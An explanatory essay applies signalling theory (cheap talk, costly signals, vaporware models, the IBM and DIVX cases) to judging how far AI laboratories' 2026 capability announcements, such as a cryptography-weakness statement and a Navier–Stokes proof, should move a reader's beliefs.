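# How to Read AI Capability Demonstrations as Strategic Signals

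## What a capability demonstration can and cannot tell you

A capability demonstration is any public act by which a company or laboratory (the announcer) tries to show what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do. The announcer chooses what to show, when and under what conditions, so outsiders see only a selection of what it knows. They have to work out how good the system is and why they are hearing about it now and in this form. Economists have studied similar problems since the 1970s, mostly involving job applicants and sellers of goods, and much of their vocabulary applies here.

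A joint announcement of 5 December 2026 is a good practice case. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026), the rival developers of the Claude and GPT models, reported that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name any algorithm, and they withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US government's "post-quantum" standards, a newer family of algorithms built to withstand attacks by quantum computers.

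The announcement is strong evidence that the AI models found real weaknesses, but it provides almost no evidence of how severe those weaknesses are. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reported that the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had already called the discovery new and valid, and had said that it concerned algorithms in current use. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) noted that neither the companies nor the US government had disclosed whether the findings only weaken some mathematical assumptions or crack an algorithm completely.

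The same text is also a strategic move by two companies with a lot at stake. It followed a week of rumour in which the cryptocurrency market lost about $200 billion in 24 hours, according to *AI's growing "cry wolf" problem strikes again* (Sabin, 2026), so both companies had reason to sound calming. They also argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, which Johnson read as resistance to proposals to restrict cryptographic research by US AI companies. They also revealed that they both have unreleased models strong enough to help find such flaws.

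### Forms and audiences

Capability demonstrations come in a handful of forms, which leave different things out of sight.

- A staged demo is a live or recorded performance on tasks that the announcer picked. Viewers see one run and have no way to count the runs before it.
- A benchmark score is a model's result on a fixed set of test tasks. It depends on the test conditions: the model version, the tools, the number of attempts, the computing budget and the grading.
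- An announced scientific result is a proof, discovery or attack that the announcer credits to a model. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) is an example: a proof that a smoothly moving fluid can reach unbounded speed in finite time, together with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.
- A dated promise names an ability or product and a time by which it will arrive. It is one kind of preannouncement, a public statement about something that others cannot yet use. If the product comes much later than promised, comes with less, or never comes, it is vaporware, whether or not anyone meant to mislead.
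- A restricted release gives a model to chosen users first, or only to them.

Announcers often combine these forms. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI said on 1 September that it would soon release its Astra model broadly, but would at first give only trusted testers its most powerful cybersecurity capabilities. That is both a preannouncement, with "soon" instead of a date, and a restricted release. The cryptography statement belongs among the scientific results, although the result itself is missing.

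An announcement is worth making because somebody may act on it. Customers who believe a claim might sign a contract, or put off buying a competitor's product while they wait for the promised one. They would have difficulty checking the claim. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026), a study of AI markets in which sellers know more than buyers, warns that companies can be selective about what they disclose in voluntary model cards and benchmark results. Investors might pay more for shares, and recruits might join the lab that appears to be ahead. Regulators might restrict a model, pay for defences against it, or decide that the developer is responsible enough to be left alone.

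Rivals might change their research plans in response to even a rumour of progress. OpenAI says that on 1 September 2026 it heard rumours that two of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, had been solved, and that it then launched an effort to solve all the open ones. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) cites this episode as documented evidence that laboratories respond to signs of each other's progress.

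One announcement reaches all these people at once, and they want to hear different things. Axios described both companies as trying to convince Wall Street that they were growing fast while assuring governments that their models posed no unacceptable risk. Audiences also change claims as they pass them on. During the encryption scare, Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, suggested in a post he later deleted that the findings were worse than a break of RSA-2048, a widely used encryption standard. According to Sabin, the laboratories had given no details, and prominent people filled the gap. To judge the laboratories' claim, a reader has to go back to what the laboratories wrote.

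### Private information, talk and signals

Private information is what the announcer knows and the audience does not, such as how many takes a demo video needed. The audience has to work out when an announcer's words or actions will reveal it.

Cheap talk is a statement that takes no money or effort to make and that nobody can check when it is made, such as an executive's remark that the next model will be a big step forward. Such statements can sometimes be believed. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) describes an imaginary firm, Rayco, that must give an applicant, Sally, either a demanding job or an easy one. Only Sally knows her ability. If she would be bored in the easy job when able and miserable in the demanding job when less able, she gains by telling the truth, and Rayco can believe her. But if the demanding job pays better and she wants it whatever her ability, she will say she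 is able even when she isn't, and Rayco learns nothing from her claim.

Most public claims about AI resemble the second case, because nearly every laboratory wants customers and investors to think its model is strong. A private report to a software maintainer about a particular bug is closer to the first. Some cases fall between the two. If Sally wants to exaggerate only somewhat, because she would be unhappy in a job far beyond her, rough statements about her ability can still be credible where exact ones would not be. A laboratory that must keep serving the customers it wins has a similar reason not to exaggerate too much.

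An announcer whose words don't convince people can send a costly signal, an act that is informative because it would do more harm to an announcer without the ability than to one with it. For example, a company can open a model to the public on the day it makes the claim, when a weak model would embarrass it within hours. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, uses the term in a related sense, for statements and actions whose sender will lose something by backing down. Signals of this second kind test whether someone means a promise. They don't prove capability, because a company may sincerely intend to build something that it turns out to be unable to build.

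Verifiable disclosure is evidence that an announcer can withhold but cannot fake, such as a working exploit that an outsider can run. The economist Paul Milgrom's *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (2009) treats markets with this kind of evidence as "persuasion games", in which sellers give buyers verifiable information to influence what they do. The recipient of such evidence only has to worry about what the announcer withheld. Even with a formal proof, which a computer can check, a mathematician has to confirm that the statement someone typed in is the one people care about.

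Economists classify equilibria, meaning stable outcomes in which nobody gains by changing course alone, by whether strong and weak announcers behave alike. In a separating equilibrium they behave differently, so their behaviour reveals which they are. If only laboratories with a real attack publish code that recovers secret keys, for example, publication identifies them. In a pooling equilibrium they all behave the same way, as when every laboratory calls its new model its most capable yet, and their behaviour reveals nothing. *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning* (2026) argues that generative AI has pushed corporate disclosure towards pooling, because a sophisticated account of a company's AI is now about as easy to write whether or not the technology exists. That argument is persuasive for prose but weaker for code that strangers can run. Even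 where false claims are as easy to make as true ones, this does no harm if nobody has a reason to lie, as in Sally's first case.

### How far a claim should move a belief

Bayes' rule turns these ideas into a procedure. It is easiest to use with odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how probable the announcement is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. Suppose a reader starts with a probability of 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and thinks the announcement is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The new odds are 3 to 4, a probability of about 43%. If the announcement is equally likely either way, the ratio is 1 and the reader should stay at 20%, however impressive the demonstration was.

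The formula applies to the conclusion the reader wants to draw, which often goes beyond the literal statement. The claim "our most capable model yet" is usually true, but a laboratory two years behind the field can make it as truthfully as the leader can, so it has a ratio close to 1 as evidence that the speaker leads the field. The cryptography statement is similarly weak evidence of severity. Companies might have withheld their methods and reassured the public whether the flaw they had found was modest or devastating, so the wording does little to distinguish the two cases.

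Sometimes a true claim even points the other way. Ding models a laboratory that holds verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability and decides whether to publish a warning, knowing that a rival may respond by speeding up. Rearranged into odds, his equation for the rival's belief is

odds that the sender is advanced, after a warning = q/(1 − q) × z_H/z_L

where q is the share of advanced laboratories among those with a dangerous finding, and z_H and z_L are the rates at which advanced and less advanced laboratories publish one. Advanced laboratories lose more if the rival speeds up, so whenever there is a real chance of that they publish less often, and z_H/z_L falls below 1. The finding may well be a sign of an advanced laboratory. The decision to publish it takes some of that inference back. This is theory without data behind it, and it assumes that the rival still has a chance to catch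 up. Where the lead is out of reach, Ding notes, news of progress would discourage the rival and the selection would reverse.

### Three questions that readers confuse

People who argue about a demonstration are often answering different questions: whether the result happened, whether it happens reliably, and whether it is progress beyond the existing trend. Confirming that it happened does not show that it is reliable or that it exceeds the trend.

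The Navier–Stokes proof exists and Lean has checked it, so the answer to the first question is yes. Reliability is much harder to judge. OpenAI set its agents, copies of a model working with tools, to work on all the open Millennium problems and a few others. When about 100 of them solved a related question about fluids without viscosity, the researchers moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes. They also passed useful insights between groups of agents. The group that succeeded had around 10,000 agents running at once, and the answer came about 88 hours after the first launch. One solved problem out of several attempted therefore can't be treated as a success rate. It would be too low because the researchers cut the other attempts short, but too high as a forecast for a randomly chosen problem because they picked their target after seeing where the agents were making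 progress.

AI was already making quick progress in mathematics that year, but the result on a Millennium problem was still a large step beyond that trend. Smithsonian Magazine lists an OpenAI model's solution to a problem that Paul Erdős posed in 1946, and a disproof of the Jacobian conjecture by the mathematician Levent Alpöge with an Anthropic model. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had also solved a related problem about fluids after almost a year's work. They made extensive use of Claude and OpenAI's coding tool Codex, according to Willison (2026) in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*. It is less clear how much of that large step came from a better model and how much from a bigger effort. OpenAI called its internal system "significantly more capable" than GPT-6 Astra but reported no attempt by Astra with the same 10,000 agents, a comparison that would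 separate the two.

We have the British agency's word that the cryptography result happened. Two laboratories found weaknesses separately, which makes a single lucky run less likely but is only a hint of reliability. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), from July, provides a useful baseline for the trend. It described an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and another on a cut-down version of the common cipher AES. Neither affected any system in production. The December findings concern algorithms that people now use, so they go further by that measure, though nobody outside a small circle can say how much further.

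### Strategic does not mean false

A claim can be true even when the announcer had a strategic motive for making it. Rivalry shaped OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement from start to finish, but the proof is correct. A rumour about competitors prompted the work, and Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI announced its result 12 hours after Buckmaster and Alpöge announced theirs. Willison reports that OpenAI's team offered to wait for Buckmaster to publish, or to let him write up their result, but would not accept Alpöge as a co-author because he worked for a competitor. A motive helps explain why an announcer spoke, but it weakens the claim as evidence only to the extent that the announcer would have said the same thing without having the ability.

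In *Ask Me Anything*, a study of how ChatGPT became the object of hype, Bareis (2026) attributes the trouble with hype to people who do not care whether what they say is true, which is not quite the same as lying. Such a speaker is equally likely to make a claim whether it is true or false, so in Bayesian terms the claim has a likelihood ratio of 1 and readers are right to ignore it. But Bareis defines hype as exaggerated and implausible, so the label cannot help a reader decide whether a new claim is hype.

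Ignoring everyone is also a mistake. Farrell and Rabin show that treating cheap talk as meaningless is always consistent with rationality, because speakers have no reason to say anything meaningful if nobody listens, and listeners then have no reason to start. But they call that outcome absurd when the parties share a language and have no reason to deceive each other. Sensible people, they write, start from the ordinary meaning of the words and then ask, "Why would she want me to think that?"

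## Working out what the announcer gains by announcing early

Announcing a product before it exists can hurt a company. Rivals learn what it is working on, customers may stop buying its current product, and it may publicly miss the date it announced. A company that announces early anyway presumably expects to gain more than it loses, and the gain depends on who is listening. Economists developed most of the theory with computers and consumer electronics in mind. They focused on customers, who may wait for the promised product, and on rivals, who may give up making a competing one.

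### Customers who wait

*Installed Base and Compatibility* (Farrell and Saloner, 1986) is the classic account of goods with network effects, such as telephones, which are worth more to each user when more people use compatible ones. The people who already own such a product are its installed base. Early buyers of an incompatible new product have few fellow users at first, so a market can stay with an old technology for too long. Farrell and Saloner call this excess inertia. The reverse, excess momentum, happens when new buyers rush to the new product and leave the installed base stranded.

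An early announcement can determine whether a new system overtakes an established one. Suppose the new system will be ready in a year. If nobody knows, everyone who buys during that year joins the old network, making it larger and harder to beat. If the maker announces the system now, some buyers wait, so the old network grows more slowly and the new one starts with customers. Levy (1996), in *Vaporware*, points out that the announcements in this model are all true and that buyers are right to believe them. Farrell and Saloner found the effect on overall welfare ambiguous.

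Buyers may also wait for a product that has no network effects. Suppose a buyer thinks the new version would be worth $1,000 more to her than the old one and has a 60% chance of arriving as promised. She will wait if going without the product until then costs her less than $600. The announcer can encourage her to wait by raising her estimate of the new version's value or its chance of arriving, or by promising a date that shortens the wait. Promises of more features and an earlier date are therefore partly substitutes.

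A buyer who holds off because of an early announcement may be right to wait. In 1995, when a federal judge asked about allegations that Microsoft practised vaporware, the U.S. Department of Justice replied in its *Memorandum of the United States of America* that information about forthcoming products generally helps consumers decide what to buy. In the department's view, antitrust law applies only to announcements that are knowingly false and also help a company gain, keep or use market power.

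### The dispute over IBM's System/360

The US government's 13-year antitrust case against IBM included a long argument over whether the company's early announcements of two machines were honest. Both machines belonged to the System/360, the family of compatible computers that IBM introduced in the mid-1960s. Dennis (1985) describes the dispute in *Folded, Spindled, and Mutilated*, a review of a book by Franklin Fisher, John McGowan and Joen Greenwood, three economists who had testified for IBM.

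Control Data Corporation was then selling the most powerful computers available, mostly to leading universities and government customers. IBM's chairman, Thomas Watson, made a competing machine a top priority. IBM formally announced its series 90 when the machine was virtually untested, without the agreement of its own legal and product test departments. Deliveries fell far behind schedule, sales were low, and one model lost more than $100 million. In late 1964, General Electric offered an advanced time-sharing computer, which many people could use at once. IBM announced its own, the 360/67, in August 1965, again without the test department's approval. The software was much harder to write than IBM had expected. IBM lost some $80 million and paid damages to some customers.

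Fisher and his colleagues defended both announcements as ordinary competition in innovation. IBM expected to make a profit, they argued, and gained techniques it could use in other products. They said that announcing a machine over the test department's objections was normal in the industry, and that the department's role was to play devil's advocate. They also thought the series 90 had not substantially harmed Control Data.

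Dennis took part in the government's internal review of the case and was only partly convinced. He notes that Control Data lost money in the two years after the series 90 appeared, which the book does not mention. Control Data had brought its own suit, which IBM settled for an estimated $100 million. Watson had written on his copy of that complaint that the charges were untrue except with respect to the model 91. The government eventually dropped its own case as "without merit". Dennis accepts that early announcements may benefit customers by helping them plan their purchases, but he thinks a court could have found that these two announcements were more than accidents.

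IBM would have lost money whether it sincerely overestimated its engineers or was willing to pay to keep customers from a rival, so its losses don't show which was true. The test department's refusal is better evidence because it shows what people inside IBM knew on the day of the announcement, but outsiders rarely see such evidence without a lawsuit.

The case also shows why a company might want to look like the leader in a market that earns it little. IBM believed that making the most powerful computer gave a company a sales advantage in other markets and attracted the best young talent. The audience for its supercomputer therefore included recruits and buyers of ordinary office computers, hardly any of whom would ever use it.

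### What DIVX did to DVD sales

The IBM case could not show how many customers had waited. In *The DVD vs. DIVX Standard War*, Dranove and Gandal (2003) tried to measure this for the early DVD market. Players went on sale in the United States in early 1997. On 8 September, the electronics retailer Circuit City announced a rival format called DIVX. Customers would pay $4 or $5 to watch a disc for 48 hours, and could then pay to unlock it again. DIVX players could play DVDs, but DVD players could not play DIVX discs. Circuit City gave no firm launch date, and for months it had no player or disc to demonstrate.

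Circuit City had two reasons to announce DIVX early. If DVD established itself quickly, DIVX would have almost no market left, and DVD's growth mainly benefited Best Buy, Circuit City's chief competitor. Several studios that had been unenthusiastic about DVD promised to release films on DIVX, so customers could reasonably fear buying the wrong machine. People on internet forums said they would wait to see which format won, and some recalled Betamax, which had lost an earlier contest between videocassette formats.

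Dranove and Gandal used monthly sales of DVD players from April 1997 to June 2000 to estimate how sales depended on price, season, the studios' support and the share of hit films available on DVD. They estimated that sales from September to December 1997 were about 20% lower than those factors would predict. A simpler comparison gives a similar figure, since sales grew by 56% from the third quarter to the fourth in 1997 and by 87% in 1998.

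The evidence is weaker than that number suggests. The t-statistic, which divides the estimate by its standard error, was −1.51, and researchers usually want a value beyond about 2 in either direction. The estimate also rests on four months in the first year of a new product. Sales had already been sluggish in the quarter before the announcement, and Dranove and Gandal say the estimate may be too high if something else was holding DVD back. It may be too low if the announcement also made studios slower to support DVD. DIVX probably reduced DVD sales, but by an uncertain amount.

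The effect did not last. In January 1998 Circuit City showed a prototype but postponed the national launch until the autumn, and fears of a format war died down. Circuit City abandoned DIVX in June 1999, after investing more than $207 million. By then at most 165,000 people owned a DIVX player, compared with at least 1.9 million who owned a DVD player. An announcement can lead customers to delay purchases and still fail to convince shareholders, and investors doubted DIVX much sooner than customers did. Between the announcement and mid-January, Circuit City's shares fell by 24% while Best Buy's rose by 89%, although Circuit City was also struggling to absorb another business.

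Dranove and Gandal do not claim to know whether Circuit City was bluffing or believed DIVX was nearly ready, but the effect on buyers would have been the same either way.

*Product Introduction Strategies in the Age of Social Media* (Mukherjee, 2017) describes a more recent case. When Apple announced the iPad in 2010, the computer maker HP kept quiet about the features of its own upcoming tablet, and Mukherjee reports that consumers and investors reacted badly to the silence. A year later HP answered the iPad 2 by announcing the TouchPad early and in detail. Some HP users put off switching to Apple, though Apple still won the market. Mukherjee's evidence is press coverage and forum posts, which support the direction of the effect but give little indication of its size.

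### When a false date pays

If a true release date makes customers wait, a false one might too. Levy asks when a company would choose to announce a false date. In his model, two firms sell equivalent products with network effects. Firm A will release an upgrade at date 3, 4 or 5, and only Firm A knows which. Firm B will never have an upgrade.

If customers knew the date of A's upgrade, the firms would split the market and sell at cost until one period before it. Customers would then all join A's network in anticipation and pay more than cost. A therefore earns part of its reward before it has delivered anything, and a firm that will be ready only at date 4 or 5 can collect that part sooner by claiming date 3.

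Whether it does so depends on what customers believed beforehand. In the table, "trusting about date 3" means they put the chance of a date-3 upgrade above one half, and "trusting about date 4" means they put the chance of a date-4 upgrade above one third.

| Customers' beliefs | Ready at date 3: announces | Ready at date 4: announces | Ready at date 5: announces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting about both dates | 3 | 3 (false) | 3 (false) |
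| Trusting about date 3 only | 3 | 4 | 3 (false) |
| Trusting about date 4 only | 3 | 4 | 4 (false) |
| Trusting about neither | 3 | 4 | 5 |

A false announcement benefits a company only when people are inclined to believe it. Levy describes successful vaporware as a firm using up its reputation for telling the truth. In the bottom row, where customers are sceptical, no company has a reason to lie, so all the announcements are true. In that case, someone who dismissed every announcement from a distrusted company would be wrong every time.

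The model assumes that each firm knows exactly when it will be ready, so it leaves out honest mistakes. Levy admits this and therefore does not recommend harsher laws. Software developers seldom know their own schedules that well, and AI researchers who promise an ability that nobody has built probably know theirs even less well.

### Rivals who might stay out

An announcement helps customers decide what to buy and rivals decide what to build. *Truth or Consequences* (Barry Bayus, Sanjay Jain and Ambar Rao, 2001) models a dominant firm that is developing a new product while a rival considers making one too. The rival does not know the dominant firm's development cost, which matters because a firm with lower costs can afford to finish sooner, leaving less for the rival. The dominant firm announces a date, the rival decides whether to go ahead, and the dominant firm pays a penalty if it is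 late.

The result depends on the size of the penalty. Suppose, using invented numbers, that keeping the rival out is worth $60 million to the dominant firm, and that the rival will stay out if it expects the new product in six months. The dominant firm can be ready in 6, 9 or 24 months, depending on its costs.

- With a penalty of $1 million for each month of delay, even the 24-month firm gains by promising six months, since being 18 months late costs it only $18 million. Every kind of firm makes the same promise, so the rival learns nothing from it and falls back on what it believed before.
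- At $10 million a month, the 24-month firm would pay $180 million for the bluff and drops out. The 9-month firm would pay $30 million to gain $60 million, so it bluffs. The rival knows this but still stays out, provided that enough of the firms promising six months can deliver.
- At $25 million a month, a three-month delay costs $75 million. Nobody bluffs, and the announced dates are accurate.

Intentional vaporware therefore needs a moderate penalty. If the penalty is too small, the promise isn't credible and the firm gains nothing by making it. The firms that bluff have low development costs, but not the lowest, because a firm with very low costs can keep the ambitious promise and a firm with high costs would miss it by too much. A bluffer in this model is a fairly capable company that will deliver somewhat late, so a reader who sees such a company miss its date should not conclude that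 it had nothing in development.

Bayus and his colleagues also studied 123 software products announced between 1985 and 1995. According to Dranove and Gandal, who cite an earlier version of the work, about half of the products shipped within three months of the announcement, while more than a fifth took over nine months.

These figures measure how long buyers waited after an announcement, not how late products were against a promised date. Even a record of missed dates would be hard to interpret. Honest forecasts would produce many late products and few early ones, because people who plan projects are commonly too optimistic and a company that finishes early may hold the product until the advertised day. Deliberate bluffing would produce the same pattern, so the asymmetry has a likelihood ratio near 1 as evidence of intent.

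A better test would be to look at which companies were late. The model predicts that bluffers will have fairly low development costs, and ordinary optimism wouldn't obviously be more common among such companies. Some of the companies behind the 123 products may have bluffed, but shipping times alone can't identify them or justify assuming that a typical late product was announced dishonestly.

### Claims that everyone makes

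An announcement can keep a rival out even if it contains no information. Haan (2003), in *Vaporware as a Means of Entry Deterrence*, studies a market in which only the established firm knows whether it has a new version of its product. If it does, a newcomer will earn nothing.

In this model, a firm with a real new product cannot prove that it has one. The only behaviour outsiders can observe is how much of the old version the firm sells. Haan proves in his *Supplemental Materials* that no separating equilibrium exists, because a firm without a new product always gains by moving its sales towards those of a firm that has one. In the pooling equilibrium, both kinds of firm behave as if a new version were on its way.

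The newcomer is not fooled. With the market's size and its highest price both set at 1, it would earn 1/36 against a firm that was bluffing and nothing against one that was not. If ρ is the probability that the established firm has no new version, and F is the cost of entering, it stays out when

ρ/36 < F

If entry costs 0.01, for example, the newcomer stays out as long as it thinks the chance of a bluff is below 36%. Its estimate was already below that, and the announcement doesn't change it, so the claim deserves no weight as evidence. The claim can still be well worth making, because a bluff keeps the newcomer from learning the truth, which would sometimes have encouraged it to enter.

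Customers lose when vaporware keeps newcomers out. Haan calculates their expected surplus, the value they get beyond what they pay, as roughly 0.125 + 0.281ρ in that case, compared with 0.125 + 0.313ρ if everyone knows the truth. Customers of honest firms can lose too. Since they cannot tell whether the new version is real, some of them pay too much for an old one that is about to become obsolete. But the chance to profit from vaporware also makes research more attractive to the established firm, because it can still bluff if the project fails. Some firms would then invest that otherwise would not, and customers might be better off as a result.

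*Vaporware, Suddenware, and Trueware* (Ofek and Turut, 2013) reaches a less bleak result by changing what is uncertain. In its model, nobody knows whether the new product will find a market, but an established firm and a potential entrant each have a private estimate. When the established firm announces a plan, it threatens the entrant with competition but may also reveal that it thinks the market is good. Its choice depends on how well it forecasts and how much it gains from customers knowing about the product in advance.

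If a firm forecasts poorly, its announcement reveals little about the market and works mostly as a threat. If it also has little to gain from customers, it announces a product it may not intend to develop, which is vaporware. If it forecasts well but has little to gain from customers, it keeps quiet about a product it is developing, which Ofek and Turut call suddenware. If it forecasts well and has a lot to gain from customers, it announces its real plans. They call this trueware, and it can emerge even when false announcements carry no penalty.

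The two models suit different kinds of AI claim. A laboratory that says it has an unreleased model far better than its public one is close to Haan's case, at least until someone outside can test the claim, because the laboratory knows whether the model exists and its competitors would all like to say the same. A laboratory that says it will put most of its effort into a new line of research is closer to Ofek and Turut's case, because the statement may attract other researchers to the same line if they respect its judgement. When such a laboratory announces a direction, it probably wants something from customers or investors that is worth the loss of secrecy. Its silence is only weak evidence that it has nothing, since a good forecaster with little to gain from customers would keep quiet.

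### News of progress in a research race

Patents and scientific priority add a complication, because the prize may go to whoever finishes first. When other teams hear that one team has made progress, they learn that they are behind, which discourages them, but also that the problem can be solved, which encourages them.

Suppose a rival thinks there is a 30% chance that a problem can be solved this year, and a 50% chance that it would get there first if so. Its overall chance of winning is 15%. Then it hears that a competitor is close. It now puts the chance that the problem is solvable at 90%, but its chance of being first at only 25%. Its overall chance has risen to 22.5%, so it should try harder. If the competitor is so far ahead that the rival's chance of being first drops to 10%, the overall chance falls to 9%, and the rival may give up.

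An announcement meant to discourage competitors therefore works best when the lead is large and the audience already believed that the problem could be solved. A vague rumour of success on a famous open problem meets neither condition, so it may attract competitors instead. OpenAI's decision to take on the Millennium problems after hearing such a rumour fits this pattern. Ding's model of warnings about dangerous capabilities centres on the same tension between discouraging competitors and encouraging them. A laboratory that understood this would hide partial progress and announce only finished results, so a lack of progress reports from a secretive laboratory is weak evidence of how far it has got.

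### Where the comparison with AI is weak

Most of these models assume that a customer who buys today is stuck with the purchase. Someone who bought a DVD player in 1997, for example, could not exchange it for a DIVX player for free. But a programmer who pays for an AI model by use can switch to another company's model from one month to the next, so the promise of a better one in the spring gives her no reason to wait. The theory applies better to a hospital or bank about to sign a multi-year contract, or to a company that has built its software around one model's features. The gain from making customers wait therefore depends on how many of them are about to commit themselves.

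Network effects are also weaker for chatbots than they were for DVD players. A film buff in 1997 needed other people to buy players so that studios would release films on DVD. A person who asks a chatbot to summarise a document gains little from other people using it, though a popular model does attract compatible tools.

Another difference is that Bayus and his colleagues, Haan, and Ofek and Turut all study one established firm and one possible entrant, while the leading AI laboratories already compete with one another. None of these laboratories is likely to abandon its next model because another has announced one. An announcement may still affect where they put their effort, or whether a smaller company starts a project. Deterrence is therefore a plausible motive for a claim about a narrow product, such as a tool for reading medical scans, but less so for a claim about a general model.

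Finally, a company can be penalised for lateness only if it has promised a date and a product that people can recognise when it arrives. Everybody could tell whether Circuit City had shipped a DIVX player. If a company promises "human-level reasoning" next year, people can argue about whether it has kept its promise. That makes the situation similar to the case of the $1 million penalty, where every kind of firm makes the same promise.

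### A procedure for finding the gain

To apply this to a particular announcement, a reader can start by naming the audience that can do something for the announcer, then write down the action the announcer wants from it. The description needs to be specific enough to be proved wrong, so "customers will delay signing with a competitor" is better than "customers will be impressed". The last step is to look for a deadline that explains the timing, such as a competitor's launch, a vote on a law or a sale of shares.

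On 1 September 2026, OpenAI promised to release Astra broadly "soon". The obvious audiences were business customers choosing a supplier and investors, since both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public. OpenAI would have wanted the customers to hold off from signing long contracts with Anthropic and the investors to expect growth. The coming share sales were a plausible deadline for the announcement. OpenAI risked little because it gave no release date. The early timing is poor evidence of how good Astra was, because OpenAI had reason to announce it then whether the model was a little better than its competitors or far better. This is not a reason to doubt that Astra existed.

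The Navier–Stokes announcement, by contrast, was aimed at mathematicians. The announcer wanted credit for the proof, and the deadline was the competing announcement by Buckmaster and Alpöge. This explains why the announcement was hurried, but it doesn't explain the proof itself.

Anyone who looks for a motive behind an announcement's timing will nearly always find one, whether the claim is true or false, because a large AI company usually has a funding round, a competitor's launch or a hearing in the next few weeks. It is more useful to ask whether the deadline would have led the company to make the same statement if it had not had the result. A deadline could easily lead a company to promise a release "soon" without one. If no deadline turns up, the most likely reason for the timing is that the company finished the work that week.

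## Judging what a false claim would cost

A company that would gain a lot from a false claim may still tell the truth because it would lose more by lying. Users may try the product and find that it fails, customers may remember a broken promise, or the company may have to pay damages. These risks make a claim more credible only if they are greater when the claim is false.

### Why expense alone proves nothing

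*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) studies employers who cannot tell in advance how productive an applicant will be. Applicants can spend money, time and effort on education to look productive. Spence showed that education separates productive applicants from the rest only if the productive ones have to spend less to get it. If everyone had to spend the same, everyone would respond to the offered wages in the same way, and employers would learn nothing from an applicant's education.

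The same condition applies to AI laboratories. Suppose a laboratory gains 8, in any unit, when customers believe that its model is strong. Opening the model to public testing costs a capable laboratory 2, mostly for computing and support. It costs a weak one 12, because users publicise the failures and customers leave. The capable laboratory comes out 6 ahead by opening its model. The weak one would lose 4, so it keeps its model closed, and customers can treat openness as evidence of ability. In general, an act separates the two when

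cost to a capable laboratory < gain if people believe it < cost to a weak laboratory

A launch event that costs either laboratory 7 fails this test. Both would hold one to gain 8 and come out 1 ahead, so the event wouldn't show which laboratory is capable. A difference in cost isn't always enough either. If public testing cost the capable laboratory 2 and the weak one 5, both would still open their models to testing, because the gain of 8 exceeds either cost.

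An act can also stop being informative when the announcer has more to gain. If a coming share sale raised the gain from 8 to 15, the weak laboratory in the original example would have a net gain of 3 from opening its model, even after the embarrassment. A reader therefore has to compare what the announcer would lose by making a false claim with what it would gain at that moment.

Spence's own example shows that a signal can be both accurate and wasteful. Some applicants produce 1 and others produce 2, and employers want to pay each applicant what they produce. An amount of education y costs the less productive applicants y and the more productive ones y/2. Employers pay 2 to anyone with at least the amount y* and 1 to everyone else. Less productive applicants skip education if 2 − y* is less than 1, and more productive applicants get it if 2 − y*/2 is more than 1. Any requirement between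 1 and 2 therefore separates the groups, and the market doesn't guarantee that employers will settle on the cheapest.

If the two groups are the same size, employers who knew nothing about anyone's education would pay everybody 1.5. With the requirement, the productive applicants end up with less than that after paying for their education. Employers learn no more from a requirement of 1.9 than from one of 1.1, so a more expensive signal is no more convincing than the cheapest one that weak applicants would not copy.

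### What unchecked statements can still convey

An executive at a weak laboratory can make the same remark as easily as one at a strong laboratory, so the remark fails Spence's test. It may still carry some information if the speaker's interests partly match the listener's, as they did when Farrell and Rabin's job applicant wanted to exaggerate only somewhat. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a speaker who knows a number, such as the quality of a product, and a listener who acts on what the speaker says. In equilibrium, the speaker in effect reports only a range that contains the number, and the report can be more informative when the two sides' interests are closer. Kono and Kandori (2021) found and repaired errors in the proof that such equilibria exist, but the theorem was correct.

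In a standard version of the model, suppose the quality of AI systems is evenly spread between 0 and 100, and a customer wants to estimate the quality of a laboratory's system as accurately as possible. The laboratory wants the estimate to be 10 points too high, enough to win some extra business without making the customer cancel in disappointment. The customer can't trust an exact score, because a laboratory whose system rates 60 would say 70.

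But the customer can trust a laboratory that chooses between only two words, "modest" for a model worth less than 30 and "good" for one worth more. On hearing "modest" the customer estimates 15, and on hearing "good" 65, the middle of each range. A laboratory whose model is worth exactly 30 would like an estimate of 40, which is 25 points from both 15 and 65, so it doesn't mind which word it uses. Laboratories below 30 prefer "modest" and those above prefer "good", so nobody gains by using the wrong word. If the laboratory wanted the estimate to be only 5 points too high, three ranges would be possible. If it wanted 25 points or more, the customer could learn nothing from any statement.

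Statements also carry no information when the announcer wants the same response whether or not they are true, as a laboratory usually does from investors. A laboratory has more reason to be accurate when it advises a paying customer on which of its two models suits a task. It may lean towards the more expensive model, but a bad recommendation will bring complaints. Its private advice therefore deserves more weight than the same words at a launch, where investors are also listening.

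### Reputation and the temptation to lie

Spence points out that job applicants appear in the market too rarely to build a reputation for honesty, so the cost of a signal takes the place of reputation. AI companies release new models repeatedly, so people can punish a company that deceived them the last time. Fisher and his colleagues used this reasoning to defend IBM's early announcements. They thought deliberate falsehood was highly improbable because it would damage a firm's reputation.

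Choi, Kristiansen and Nahm (2005), whose paper shares the title *Vaporware* with Levy's, examine when that argument holds. In their model, a firm goes through two product cycles. In each cycle, it learns whether its coming product is good or weak and makes an announcement. Buyers then either buy an existing product or wait, and later find out whether the new product is good. They have no claim against the firm if it disappoints them. Firms differ in θ, the probability that any given product will be good. Each firm knows its own θ, but buyers know only how θ is distributed among firms.

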